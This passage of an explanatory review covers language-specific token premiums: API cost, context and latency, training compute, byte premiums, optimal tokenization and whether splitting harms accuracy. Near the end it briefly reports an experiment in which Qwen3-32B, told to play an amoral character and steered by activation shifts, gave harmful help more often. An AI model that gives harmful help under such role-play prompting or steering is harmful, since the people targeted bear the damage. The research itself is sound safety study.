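The last column divides every French count by the same English count, so it shows differences that the premium doesn't. Mistral's French premium is lower than GPT-4o's only because Mistral uses more tokens for English. Meta's Llama 3 tokenizer has a French premium of 1.58, the highest Serval measured, but it uses at most about 85,000 tokens for French, far fewer than Claude 5. Claude 5 also uses more tokens than the others for Chinese, the only other language Serval tested with it.

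Tokenizers built for particular languages can also have low premiums partly because they use more tokens for English. Sarvam-1, from the Indian company Sarvam AI, has a premium of only 1.07 for Marathi, but Arimbur and colleagues found that it needs 17 percent more tokens than GPT-4o for English. Measured against GPT-4o's English count, its Marathi figure is 1.25, which is much better than GPT-4o's own 1.82 but still not close to parity.

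A high token count doesn't necessarily mean a high bill, since providers set different prices per token. To match Mistral's cost for the French sentences, a provider using the Claude 5 tokenizer would have to charge about 42 percent less per token. Customers can compare providers by multiplying the number of tokens in one of their own typical documents by each provider's price per token. The premium is more useful for comparing languages on the same model.

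### What a premium of 3 costs

Meitei, a language of north-eastern India, has a premium of about 3 with GPT-4o's tokenizer when written in the Bengali script. Suppose a company's typical customer support chat takes 800 input tokens and 400 output tokens in English. In November 2026, GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The figures below also assume that the model writes 100 tokens per second and that an English word takes 1.22 tokens, the average Somide measured.

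| | English | Language with a premium of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output tokens per chat | 800 and 400 | 2,400 and 1,200 |
| Price of 100,000 chats | $600 | $1,800 |
| Content that fits in a 128,000-token window | about 105,000 English words | the equivalent of about 35,000 English words |
| Time to write one answer | 4 seconds | 12 seconds |

Arimbur and colleagues worked out the same example in rupees using measured premiums. A month of 100,000 chats would cost about 56,600 rupees in English, 102,800 in Marathi and 283,600 in Odia. These estimates assume that customer chats have the same premiums as the FLORES-200 sentences.

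The gap is often smaller because developers commonly write a model's standing instructions in English, whatever language the customer uses. If each chat in the dollar example also includes 2,000 tokens of English instructions, a chat costs 1.1 cents in English and 2.3 cents in the other language, so the ratio falls from 3 to about 2.1.

Context is harder to save, since a long conversation or document in the customer's language takes up space in the context window at the full premium. Serval simulated an AI agent that adds 5,000 English tokens' worth of text to its history at every step. With a French premium of 1.41, a 128,000-token window fills up at step 19, compared with step 26 in English. A larger window takes more steps to fill in both languages, but the ratio between them stays the same.

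The time to write an answer grows roughly in line with the premium, because the model produces output one token at a time. When it reads the prompt, though, it can process many tokens at once. Petrov and colleagues timed RoBERTa, an older model that reads text but doesn't write it, on the FLORES-200 sentences. Shan sentences had almost 19 times as many tokens as English ones but took only about twice as long to process. Evidently, most of the time spent on a short sentence didn't depend on its number of tokens. So the delay that users notice probably comes mainly from the length of the answer.

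Developers can add entries to a model's existing vocabulary, as Churchill and Skiena propose in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, but users can't change the tokenizer and can only switch models. Switching can save a lot of money, because prices differ between models by more than most premiums. Arimbur and colleagues estimate that the Odia service would cost about 5,100 rupees a month on Sarvam's largest model, less than a fiftieth of its cost on GPT-4o. They did not compare the quality of the answers.

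Running a free model on one's own computer avoids usage fees but not the token premium. Roy and colleagues found a Bengali premium of about 4.5 with the freely available Qwen2.5 and Mistral-7B, compared with 1.56 with GPT-4o. If a school runs one of these models to save money, the extra tokens use more memory and make responses slower.

### Does doubling the tokens quadruple the cost?

Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) claim in *The Token Tax* that doubling the number of tokens quadruples the cost of training. They estimate that training Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, cost $105 million, and that it would cost $420 million for a language with twice as many tokens and $2.6 billion for one with five times as many.

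The claim rests on attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the others in the text. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. But most of a model's computation usually consists of passing each token through its parameters, and that work only doubles. If attention makes up a share s of the computation for the English text, then a language with premium P needs

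P × (1 + (P − 1) × s)

times as much computation. With s at 10 percent, a premium of 2 multiplies the work by 2.2 and a premium of 5 multiplies it by 7. The factors of 4 and 25 that Lundin and colleagues use would require attention to account for all of the computation.

Even this formula overstates the effect on training. Developers divide training text into sequences of a fixed maximum length, and the model compares tokens only within a sequence. Twice as many tokens therefore make about twice as many sequences of the same length, so the computation for attention about doubles, as does the rest of the training computation. Lundin and colleagues mistakenly square the size of the whole training text, as if it were one sequence. Without the squaring, their estimates would be $210 million and $525 million. If the developer fixes the number of training tokens in advance, the cost doesn't rise.

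For a model in use, their own figures show that a language with twice as many tokens as English has twice the price and waiting time, not four times. Petrov and colleagues also found that processing time rose linearly with the number of tokens, not with its square. Attention takes a larger share of the computation when prompts are very long. Serval calculates that French premiums of 1.36 to 1.58 multiply the attention computation by 1.85 to 2.5, but notes that many newer models limit how far back most of their attention reaches.

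A customer's bill can still grow faster than the premium because of providers' pricing rules. Google charges $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens and $4 for longer ones. In Serval's simulation, the agent resends its whole history at every step, so the French version crosses this limit at step 29 and the English version at step 41. Between those steps, each French prompt costs 2.8 times as much as the English one. The total extra cost of French climbs from 41 percent to 112 percent, then falls to 51 percent by step 80. The simulation leaves out the discounts that many providers give for text they have already processed. Somide puts these discounts at 50 to 90 percent, which would make the cost difference much smaller.

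## Does a token premium reduce what a model learns from a given amount of text?

A Telugu novel has the same content whether a tokenizer splits it into 100,000 tokens or, with a token premium, 300,000. How much a model learns from it depends on what the developer limits. If the number of tokens is limited, training may stop before the model has processed the whole novel. If only the supply of text is limited, the model trains on the whole novel but uses more computation. If computation is limited, the developer has to use less text, a smaller model or both.

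Comparing these cases across languages requires measuring how much content each language's text holds. Developers usually report the text's size in bytes, which can be badly misleading.

### How much a gigabyte holds

The same content can take several times as much storage in one language as in another. Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, measure the difference with the byte premium:

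byte premium of L = bytes for a text in L / bytes for the same text in English

Researchers have calculated byte premiums for 1,155 languages from translated texts. In their main source, a large collection of translations in 188 languages, the premium ranges from 0.78 for Cape Verdean Creole to 5.10 for Burmese. It depends on the number of characters a text needs as well as the bytes per character. Most Japanese characters take three bytes, for example, but Japanese needs so few of them that its byte premium is only 1.32.

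Georgian has a byte premium of 4.34, so a gigabyte of Georgian holds about as much content as 230 megabytes of English. Dividing the FineWeb2 sizes given earlier by the byte premiums changes some of the rankings:

| Language | Size (gigabytes) | Byte premium | Equivalent in English (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgian | 25 | 4.34 | 5.8 |
| Telugu | 14 | 2.62 | 5.3 |
| Icelandic | 10 | 1.15 | 8.7 |
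| Swahili | 3.1 | 1.07 | 2.9 |
| Amharic | 2.5 | 1.72 | 1.5 |

Georgian takes up two and a half times as much storage as Icelandic but has about a third less content. Telugu takes up 4.5 times as much storage as Swahili but has 1.8 times as much content.

Byte premiums for individual languages can be very inaccurate. The same source gives 1.97 for Irish and 0.99 for Scottish Gaelic, which are closely related and both use the Latin alphabet, so some of the translations probably don't match in content. Georgian's premium of 4.34 also looks high, because no Georgian letter takes more than three bytes, so the text would need at least 45 percent more characters than English. But even with a premium of 3, Georgian would have slightly less content in FineWeb2 than Icelandic.

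Most of the extra bytes are predictable. Nearly every letter in a Georgian text starts with the same two bytes, and only the third distinguishes one letter from another. When Arnett and colleagues compressed the texts with gzip, a common program for shrinking files, a byte premium of 4 fell to about 1.7.

A tokenizer can also pack predictable bytes into longer tokens, so a language with a high byte premium may have a low token premium. The two are related through the compression rate, the average number of bytes per token:

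token premium = byte premium × (bytes per token in English / bytes per token in L)

Hindi has a byte premium of about 2.4. If a tokenizer averages 4.5 bytes per token in English and 6.75 in Hindi, the token premium is 1.6. If it averages 4.5 in both, the token premium is 2.4.

### Do the corrected sizes predict quality better?

If the byte premium gives a truer measure of training text, corrected sizes should better predict how well models do in each language. Arnett and colleagues tested this with ten multilingual models and five benchmarks covering 22 languages. They predicted each score from the language's share of the training data, first as the developers reported it and then divided by the byte premium. The corrected shares predicted the scores better, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.13). The test was weak because nine of the ten models were different sizes of BLOOM or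 mT0, so it compared only about three training mixes.

Language models tend to do worse in languages such as Turkish, which build words from strings of endings with one meaning each, than in languages such as English, where one ending often has several meanings. Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, found this gap even among single-language models trained on equal numbers of tokens. The gap was smaller and no longer significant (p = 0.077) in another set of single-language models, whose developers had scaled the amount of text by the byte premium. Arnett and Bergen concluded that differences in the amount of data, not in grammar, explained most of the gap.

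*Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux, 2025) points out that this conclusion is too strong. The two sets of models also differed in their tokenizers, vocabulary sizes and languages, any of which could have narrowed the gap. And a p-value of 0.077 is hardly evidence that there is no gap, since chance alone would produce one at least that large only about once in 13 tries.

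Poelman and colleagues propose training pairs of models with the same language, tokenizer and design, one on ten megabytes of text and the other on ten megabytes multiplied by the language's byte premium. This would show how much the extra text helps. Showing that it makes models in different languages perform equally well would also require a fair way to compare their scores. Dividing by the byte premium is a sensible way to compare the content of two text collections, but there is still little evidence that it predicts model quality.

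### A fixed number of tokens, or all the text

Suppose a developer allots three billion training tokens to a language whose available text has as much content as three billion tokens of English. With a token premium of 1, the model reads all of the text once. With a premium of 3, the same text takes nine billion tokens, so the model reads only a third of it. Under the Chinchilla law, with β at 0.3, reading a third of the text makes the part of the loss due to limited data 39 percent larger.

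Suppose a language has only as much content as 100 million English tokens, and the developer trains the model on all of it six times. This takes 600 million tokens with a premium of 1 and 1.8 billion with a premium of 3. The model is trained on the same text the same number of times either way, but the higher premium triples the computation. That may hardly matter, since the extra 1.2 billion tokens would add only about 0.1% to a training run of a trillion tokens.

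Languages with little text usually resemble the second example. Glocker, Kukk and colleagues (2025), in *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality*, trained multilingual models on twelve languages besides English. They set the budget in characters and allowed at most six passes over any language's text, following a method from *UniMax* (2023). Eight of the languages reached that cap:

| Language | Tokens available | Tokens read | Passes |
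|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Sámi | 74.9 million | 449 million | 6 |
| Shona | 136 million | 816 million | 6 |
| Zulu | 200 million | 1.2 billion | 6 |
| Faroese | 230 million | 1.4 billion | 6 |
| Swahili | 1.24 billion | 7.4 billion | 6 |
| Persian | 60.5 billion | 60.5 billion | 1 |
| Swedish | 64.2 billion | 64.2 billion | 1 |

Glocker and colleagues set each language's budget in characters, so a worse tokenizer would have raised the token counts for Northern Sámi, Swedish and Persian without removing any text. If they had set the budgets in tokens, a worse tokenizer could have meant that the models were never trained on some of the Swedish and Persian text. The smaller languages would at first have lost only repeat passes over the same text.

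The way software prepares training data can still reduce how much text a model reads in a scarce language. Meister and colleagues sampled documents without regard to the tokenizer, so Tamil had the same share of the sample in every run. But their software packed the documents into sequences of 2,048 tokens and discarded whatever didn't fit, which was between 30 and 44 percent of the sampled text. With a tokenizer built only from English, Tamil's share of the text the model read was 41 percent lower than its share of the sample. Presumably the software cut more from each Tamil document because the tokenizer split it into so many tokens.

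Differences in how much text models are trained on can also make a tokenizer look better than it is. Meister and colleagues found that, within each language, tokenizers that packed more bytes into a token generally gave a lower loss. But when they used four methods to adjust for the amount of text each model was trained on, this link was significant under only one.

A comparison across languages gives no clear answer either. Arnett and Bergen studied single-language models trained on equal numbers of tokens and found no correlation between how many tokens a language needs for a standard text and how well its model predicts. But they measured prediction by perplexity, which is based on loss per token and so could hide a disadvantage for languages that need more tokens.

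### When computation is the limit

A developer with a fixed amount of computation has to decide how large to make the model and how much text to train it on. Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues worked out how the best choice depends on the compression rate in *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026).

Changing an ordinary tokenizer's compression rate usually means changing its vocabulary, which also changes the number of parameters. The researchers avoided this by using the Byte Latent Transformer, which reads and writes single bytes but does most of its computation on longer segments. A small encoder turns each segment into one internal token, a large central network processes these tokens, and a small decoder turns the results back into bytes. A new segment starts wherever the next byte is hard to predict. The researchers could set the average segment length by changing the threshold for "hard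 to predict", without changing the size of the model.

They trained 988 of these latent-tokenized models that averaged 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 12 bytes per token. Another 320 models used subword tokenizers, as most commercial models do. The tokenizers ranged from one that splits text into single characters, through three versions of Llama 3's BPE tokenizer, to SuperBPE, whose tokens can span several words. The models had between 50 million and 6.7 billion parameters and were trained on between four billion and 1.1 trillion bytes of text.

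The computation for training is approximately

C = 6 × N × B / T

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters in the main part of the model, B the bytes of text and T the bytes per token. With C and T fixed, a larger model has to read less text. For each combination of C and T, Limisiewicz and colleagues found the balance that gave the lowest loss, and then fitted a formula to the best amounts of text (B\*) and parameters (N\*):

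B\* = B₀ × C^α × T^β

N\* = N₀ × C^(1 − α) × T^(1 − β)

The value of β shows which unit of text a developer should use. It would be 1 if the best number of tokens for a given computing budget were the same however long the tokens were, and 0.5 if the best number of bytes per parameter were the same instead. The fitted value was 0.479 for the latent-tokenized models and 0.446 for the subword models. Because α was also close to 0.5, the best number of bytes per parameter hardly changed with the budget.

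For English, the best ratio was about 60 bytes of training text per parameter. That is about 13 tokens per parameter with Llama 3's tokenizer, which averages 4.57 bytes per token, but 60 with single-byte tokens. A developer who uses the same number of tokens per parameter with every tokenizer will train on too little text when the tokens are short. At 13 tokens per parameter, a model whose tokenizer has a third of Llama 3's compression rate would train on only 20 bytes per parameter.

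According to the formula, if the same text takes three times as many tokens and the computing budget stays fixed, a developer gets the best result by cutting the text to about 59 percent and the model to about 56 percent of their previous sizes.

A further formula gives the lowest loss that a model can reach with a given budget and compression rate:

L\* = L₀ × C^γ + F × ln²(C^δ × T / T₀) + E

The first term shrinks as computation grows, and E is the loss that remains however large the budget is. The middle term is zero at the best compression rate, T₀ / C^δ, and grows as tokens become either shorter or longer than that. The lowest losses of the latent-tokenized models, in bits per byte, follow this pattern:

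| Bytes per token | Loss with 10²⁰ operations | Loss with 2 × 10²¹ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.016 | 0.874 |
| 2 | 0.969 | 0.849 |
| 4 | 0.960 | 0.848 |
| 6 | 0.963 | 0.854 |
| 8 | 0.975 | 0.865 |
| 12 | 0.999 | 0.884 |

The fitted optimum fell from 3.7 bytes per token at the smaller budget to 3.3 at the larger one. The subword models showed the same trend. At the largest budget, disabling 90 percent of the Llama 3 tokenizer's vocabulary, which shortens its tokens, lowered the loss slightly, from 0.848 to 0.847.

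At the larger budget, models with two-byte tokens reached nearly the same loss as models with four-byte tokens, even though they needed twice as many tokens for the same text. Halving T while keeping C fixed roughly halves N × B, so the models with two-byte tokens must have read less text, had fewer parameters or both. Their similar loss therefore suggests that finer splitting helped them learn more from the text they read. Limisiewicz and colleagues suspect that the benefit comes from the extra computation a model does on a sentence when it is split into more tokens, but they did not test this by training models of the same size on the same text.

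With 10²⁰ operations, using three times as many tokens as the optimum raises the loss by about 0.04 bits per byte under the formula for latent-tokenized models and by 0.07 under the one for subword models. Cutting the computation to a half or a fifth raised the loss by about as much. So if computation is the limit, a moderate premium may do little harm, but one that brings the token count to several times the optimum can raise the loss substantially.

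### How many tokens should Hindi need?

Limisiewicz and colleagues repeated the experiment with latent-tokenized models in five other languages, training separate models for each with 10²⁰ operations. They also made an artificial version of English by inserting dummy bytes until the text was twice as long. They call the byte premium "parity" and measured it on the FLORES-200 sentences, so their values differ slightly from those of Arnett, Chang and Bergen.

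| Language | Byte premium | Best bytes per parameter | Best bytes per token | Token premium at the optimum | Loss (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 62.1 | 3.71 | 1.0 | 0.960 |
| French | 1.2 | 57.8 | 4.16 | 1.1 | 0.795 |
| Vietnamese | 1.4 | 61.2 | 5.11 | 1.0 | 0.602 |
| Arabic | 1.6 | 75.8 | 4.58 | 1.3 | 0.564 |
| Russian | 2.0 | 96.3 | 5.67 | 1.3 | 0.461 |
| English, padded | 2.0 | 91.1 | 6.97 | 1.1 | 0.492 |
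| Hindi | 2.6 | 95.5 | 8.09 | 1.2 | 0.337 |

The token premiums in the table are calculated with the formula that links them to byte premiums. They are all between 1.0 and 1.3, so the models did best when each language needed about as many tokens as English, or slightly more. With current tokenizers, most languages have premiums above 1.3.

Languages with higher byte premiums generally did best with more bytes per token. Encoding length helps to explain why, because it can shift the optimum without any difference in grammar. Padding English to double its bytes, without changing the language or content, raised the best number of bytes per token by a factor of 1.87.

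Padding also raised the total loss on the same text by about 2.5 percent (twice 0.492 is 0.984, compared with 0.960 without padding). This may be because the researchers limited each training example to 8,192 bytes. If they kept that limit for the padded text, the model had only half as much earlier text to predict the next byte from.

Bits per byte can be compared safely only within one language, so the low figure for Hindi in the last column doesn't mean that Hindi is easier to learn. Multiplying each loss by the language's byte premium gives 0.96 for English, 0.92 for Russian and 0.88 for Hindi. These figures are much closer together than the original losses, although the test texts were not translations of one another.

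Limisiewicz and colleagues then compared the best compression rates with those of the tokenizers of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and EuroLLM, a model for European languages. These tokenizers tend to pack too few bytes into each token for Hindi and Vietnamese, and too many for English and Arabic. Serval measured Hindi token premiums of 4.56 with Qwen's tokenizer and 1.61 with GPT-4o's. If both tokenizers average 4.6 bytes per token in English, Qwen's would average roughly 2.6 in Hindi, a third of the best value in the table, and GPT-4o's roughly 7.4, which is close to the best value. So the finding doesn't apply to all tokenizers.

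All of these optimal rates come from models trained on one language at a time, whereas most commercial models share their parameters among many languages. In a smaller test, Limisiewicz and colleagues trained models on all six languages together, with about the same amount of content in each. The best number of bytes per token was lower in every language than when it was trained alone, at 3.4 for English and 6.3 for Hindi. The corresponding token premiums were between 1.1 and 1.4, which supports fairly equal token counts when languages share a model too. The best number of bytes per parameter became nearly the same for all six languages, at about 70.

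Latent-tokenized models may also be harmed less by short tokens than other models are. Their encoder and decoder process every byte, and their segments start where the text becomes hard to predict, whereas a subword tokenizer with few Hindi entries may cut a word in the middle of a letter. At the largest budget, the subword models had a loss of 0.903 with single-character tokens and 0.848 with Llama 3's tokenizer. Single-byte tokens raised the latent-tokenized models' loss by only about half as much.

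Hindi and Vietnamese are not truly low-resource languages either. FineWeb2 has 121 gigabytes of Hindi but only 3.1 of Swahili, which at 60 bytes per parameter would be enough for a model of about 50 million parameters. Developers train far larger models than that and repeat the Swahili text, so for Swahili they are limited by the amount of text rather than by computation. Splitting the text into smaller tokens might then do little harm or even help, because the model would do more computation on each sentence and would read all the text anyway. None of the runs by Limisiewicz and colleagues could test this, because even their smallest training set, at four billion bytes, was larger than all the Swahili or Amharic text in FineWeb2.

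## Do heavily split languages perform worse because of the splitting?

Language models tend to score lower in languages that their tokenizers split into many tokens, but the splitting may not be the cause. A shortage of training text can lead to both the extra tokens and the low scores. When researchers allow for the amount of text, the link often shrinks, and for some measures it disappears. Any remaining link could come from splitting or from rough estimates of how much text each model had.

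### African languages

Lundin and colleagues tested 11 models on AfriMMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages that covers elementary mathematics, global facts, geography, microeconomics and international law. On average, the models scored 30 percentage points lower in the African languages than in English. For the ten models with public tokenizers, the researchers measured each language's fertility, the average number of tokens per word. For each model and subject, they then fitted a straight line to fertility and accuracy across the languages.

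All 50 lines slope downward, meaning that higher fertility (more tokens per word) goes with lower accuracy. But only 24 of the slopes are statistically significant, and only 12 remain significant after correcting for the number of tests. In those 12 cases, each extra token per word goes with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 points. Five of the 12 are in microeconomics and none are in global facts. Lundin and colleagues wrote in an earlier abstract that fertility "reliably predicts accuracy", but in the current version they say that the link is significant in about half of the cases.

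Ten of the 12 strongest results come from the four models with the lowest average scores in the African languages. The closest fit is for Aya 23 in elementary mathematics, where fertility accounts for 52 percent of the variation in accuracy. But Aya 23 averaged 25.8 percent on those four-option questions, where guessing would give 25 percent, so it had hardly any mathematical ability in these languages for splitting to reduce.

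Even the steepest line can't account for the whole gap with English. It belongs to Llama 3.1 405B in microeconomics, where the model scored 97 percent in English and averaged 40.5 percent in the African languages:

accuracy (%) = 95.3 − 18.5 × tokens per word

At 1.5 tokens per word, roughly the figure for English, the line predicts 68 percent. If the link were entirely causal, reducing token counts to English levels would close about half the gap, and Llama would still score almost 30 points lower than in English.

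The gap can also change while the tokenizer stays the same. DeepSeek R1 uses the same tokenizer as DeepSeek V3 but works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 scored 23 points lower in the African languages than in English, while V3 scored 34 points lower. R1's scores were also less strongly linked to fertility in four of the five subjects. Reasoning may help a model cope with fragmented words, or it may help in any language the model knows poorly.

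Lundin and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of fertility (tokens per word) from that of the amount of training text. Fertility is also high in languages with long words, such as Swahili (2.8) and Zulu (2.6), so some of the link between fertility and worse performance could come from the languages' grammar.

### Allowing for the amount of text

Researchers often deal with this problem by adding an estimate of how much training text each language has to the statistical analysis. They can then check whether, among languages with similar amounts of text, the more heavily split ones still score lower. Chiu did this for seven models and 11 languages, using a set of difficult exam questions called MMLU-ProX.

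Fertility was a weak predictor of scores. It fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065), and further short (p = 0.14) once Chiu controlled for the amount of text in each language, measured by its number of Wikipedia articles. The share of words that the tokenizer keeps whole predicted scores much better. A language one standard deviation higher on this measure scored 5.7 points higher, and the same control reduced that difference by about a quarter, to 4.3 points.

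But the number of Wikipedia articles is only a rough guide to what a developer trained on. When Chiu instead used the share of the tokenizer's vocabulary that is in the language's script, fertility became a significant predictor. The result depends on how the amount of training text is estimated, and the true amounts per language are not public.

A poor estimate of how much training text each language has can make splitting look harmful when it isn't. Suppose a developer adds a large collection of Korean web text to the training data and builds the tokenizer from the same mix. More Korean words become single tokens, and the model also learns more Korean. A researcher who estimates the amount of Korean training text from the number of Korean Wikipedia articles would miss the added text and attribute the better scores to the reduced splitting.

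Chiu also compared five sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, which all have the same tokenizer and training mix. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the score by 34.9 points in English, where the tokenizer keeps 64 percent of words whole, and by 25.8 points in Hindi, where it keeps 4 percent whole. Across the 11 languages, the correlation between whole words and gains from size was 0.91, or 0.78 with Wikipedia taken into account. The comparison controls only for differences between models, although Chiu calls it a controlled experiment. At every size, English has more whole words and almost certainly more training text than Hindi, so the comparison can't separate the effect of splitting from the effect of training text.

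Results for Indian languages are similar. *IndicDBBench* (2026) tests how well models turn questions into database queries in five Indian languages and in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Across 24 combinations of model and language, the correlation between the token premium of the questions and the loss in accuracy relative to English was 0.59. DeepSeek V3.2 needed 2.1 to 3.9 times as many tokens as for English and lost at most 5.6 points. Llama 3.3 needed up to 8.7 times as many and had the largest losses.

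These two models differ in much more than their tokenizers, though, and Llama also lost a lot in Hindi, which its tokenizer handles fairly well. *IndicDBBench* attributes that loss to how much Hindi Llama saw in training. Without Hinglish, the correlation across the five Indian languages is only 0.47, which could easily arise by chance with so few languages. *IndicDBBench* therefore treats splitting as one contributing factor.

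### Do long words make a language harder to model?

Models tend to do worse in agglutinative languages such as Turkish, which string many endings together, than in fusional languages such as English. Arnett and Bergen tested three explanations for this gap, two of which involve the tokenizer.

One explanation was that tokenizers cut words in the wrong places. Splitting *books* into *book* and *s* separates the noun from its plural ending, while splitting it into *boo* and *ks* obscures both. Arnett and Bergen measured how often tokenizers for 22 languages cut words between the stem and the ending, excluding words that stayed whole. The tokenizers did so in 66 percent of words in agglutinative languages and 53 percent in fusional ones, whereas the explanation requires the agglutinative share to be lower. Models also did not predict text better in languages with better-placed cuts.

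The second explanation was that agglutinative languages get worse tokenizers in general. They did need more tokens for the same text, but only 3.5 percent more on average, and token counts did not correlate with how well the models predicted. Arnett and Bergen also measured how evenly each tokenizer used its vocabulary, which accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in the models' predictions, compared with 10 percent for the type of language. But each tokenizer served a single language, so the results are weak evidence about premiums of 5 or 10 in shared tokenizers.

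Arnett and Bergen accepted the remaining explanation, the amount of text, because the performance gap was no longer significant in models with text scaled by byte premium. They add that children learn regular strings of endings early, which gives no reason to expect agglutinative languages to be harder to learn.

Poelman and colleagues dispute each step. Besides objecting to the last comparison, they point out that the measure of where tokenizers cut covers only one boundary per word and doesn't penalise extra cuts. A tokenizer that splits *gathered* into eight single letters gets a perfect score, because one of its seven cuts falls before *-ed*. The measure also leaves out boundaries between successive endings, which are common in agglutinative languages.

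When Poelman and colleagues scored all the boundaries and penalised unnecessary cuts, neither type of language scored consistently higher. On a scale from 0 to 100, Hungarian scored 56, Turkish 47 and Finnish 25, while Swedish scored 43, English 40 and Portuguese 16. They also found that only three languages appeared in all three of Arnett and Bergen's tests. Arnett and Bergen had therefore ruled out explanations for one set of languages and accepted an explanation for a different set.

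Their most basic objection concerns perplexity, the measure of prediction on which the dispute is based. A Spanish question about playing chess can be translated as "Do you know how to play chess?" or "Can you play chess?". An English model might have a perplexity of 22 on the first and 18 on the second. If a Spanish model has a perplexity of 20 on the original, the choice of translation determines which model looks better. A long text should even out some of these differences, but perplexity also depends on how the tokenizer splits each language.

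Poelman and colleagues suggest that the number of tokens a word is split into may matter less than how hard each token is to predict. Prediction is harder when many different tokens can plausibly come next, so they measured how many different neighbours each token has within words. In speeches from the European Parliament, the average was 2.1 for English, 4.0 for German and 7.1 for Finnish. Their account would explain why agglutinative languages have higher perplexity, but they haven't yet tested whether their measure predicts how well models do.

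### What would a clean test need?

A clean test has to change the tokenizer while keeping the language and text the same. The models should also have the same design and size, and be trained for the same number of passes over the text. Testing several tokenizers, from coarse to fine, would also show whether only extreme splitting hurts performance.

Researchers could compare the models by bits per byte, or by accuracy on a fixed set of questions if the models do better than guessing. Since finer splitting makes a model do more computation on each sentence, researchers should also compare models trained with equal amounts of computation. Otherwise, the benefit of the extra computation could cancel out any harm from the splitting.

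Repeating this in languages with plentiful and scarce text would show whether scarcity makes splitting more harmful. The training text should cover the same subjects in every language, ideally through translations of the same documents, so that one language isn't represented by news and another by the Bible. Researchers should also report results for each language separately, since averages for agglutinative and fusional languages can hide large differences within each group. Meister and colleagues trained many of their models for such comparisons.

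Observational studies could also improve if developers published each language's share of the training text, because researchers wouldn't have to rely on Wikipedia or web statistics. Pairs of languages with similar shares but very different token premiums would be especially informative.

### Does the assistant itself change?

Models vary between languages in more than accuracy. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) looked for differences across 31 languages in how Alibaba's Qwen3-32B represents its own role as a helpful assistant.

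A model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. Yoo and colleagues averaged these numbers over answers the model gave as its usual self, and again over answers it gave while playing characters such as a shaman or a soldier. Subtracting the second average from the first gives an arrow that points from role-playing toward the ordinary assistant. Its length shows how far apart the two states are.

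The arrows point in quite different directions. Their similarity to the English arrow ranges from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, where 1 means the same direction. Two runs in English agreed at 0.97 and two in Swahili at 0.89, so random variation can't explain most of the difference. Languages with a larger share of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, tend to have longer arrows that are closer in direction to the English one.

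Splitting could produce this pattern artificially. The averages run over tokens, and small fragments carry little meaning, so in a heavily split language they could blur the difference between the two states. To check, Yoo and colleagues measured fertility as tokens per character and put it into the same analysis as web share:

| | Length of arrow | Similarity to English arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with web share | 0.90 | 0.77 |
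| Correlation with fertility | −0.76 | −0.88 |
| Effect of web share, allowing for fertility | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Effect of fertility, allowing for web share | not significant (p = 0.54) | −0.43 |

The last two rows are in standard deviations. Fertility has no detectable effect on the arrow's length once web share is in the analysis, but its effect on similarity to English is nearly as large as that of web share. The main result held in a check with tokens per word, which left out four languages that don't put spaces between words.

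The remaining link with fertility may come from splitting, or from errors in using web share to estimate how much of Qwen's training text is in each language. These errors could be large, as Chinese shows. It has one of the largest web shares, yet its similarity to English is only 0.62 and its arrow is the longest. Yoo and colleagues note that Qwen's Chinese developer probably used more Chinese text than the language's web share suggests.

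The differences also affect behaviour, though only slightly in Yoo and colleagues' experiment. They gave the model harmful requests in nine languages, with instructions to play an amoral character, and then shifted its activations away from the assistant state. The model gave harmful help 2.1 percentage points more often when they shifted along the language's own direction than when they used the English one. They didn't test whether splitting contributed to this difference.

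### Whose culture does the model recognise?

If a model's Swahili arrow differs from its English one, the model may just represent the assistant less clearly in a language it handles less well. The difference doesn't show that the model has a more Swahili outlook when it answers in Swahili. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) studies culture more directly. Naous and Xu collected 58,086 names from Arab and Western culture, such as those of people, places, foods and sports clubs, in both Arabic and English. They put samples of these names into matching passages in the two languages and asked models to pick them out. The table gives the percentage that Llama 3.3 70B got right.

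| Type of name | Arab, in Arabic | Western, in Arabic | Arab, in English | Western, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7 | 95.6 | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| Women's names | 63.4 | 77.4 | 99.9 | 99.1 |
| Sports clubs | 68.6 | 79.0 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| Foods | 84.1 | 84.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Drinks | 82.7 | 78.2 | 99.1 | 97.7 |

Llama did worst on Arab names in Arabic, where one might expect it to do best. Naous and Xu trace much of the problem to ambiguity. The name of the Arab dish makloube, for example, also means "flipped" in Arabic, whereas "lasagna" written in Arabic letters means only the dish. Among common Arab place names, the largest models got barely 70 percent right when the name had a second meaning, while most models got nearly 90 percent of the others right.

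Models did worst on Arab place names that the tokenizer kept as a single token, especially ambiguous ones, and better on names that it split. If heavy splitting caused poor performance, they should have done worst on the names with the most tokens. The weakness on single-token names was clearest in ARBERT, a model trained only on Arabic, whose vocabulary has 93,000 Arabic tokens. Models with medium-sized Arabic vocabularies did best on these names.

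Naous and Xu suggest that names that are also everyday words are harder for a model when they are single tokens, because the model then receives the same token for both meanings. But a word split into fragments also has the same fragments in both senses. Frequency could explain the pattern instead, since tokenizers keep common words whole and a name that is also an everyday word is likely to be common. Naous and Xu didn't retrain any model with a different tokenizer, so they can't tell these explanations apart.

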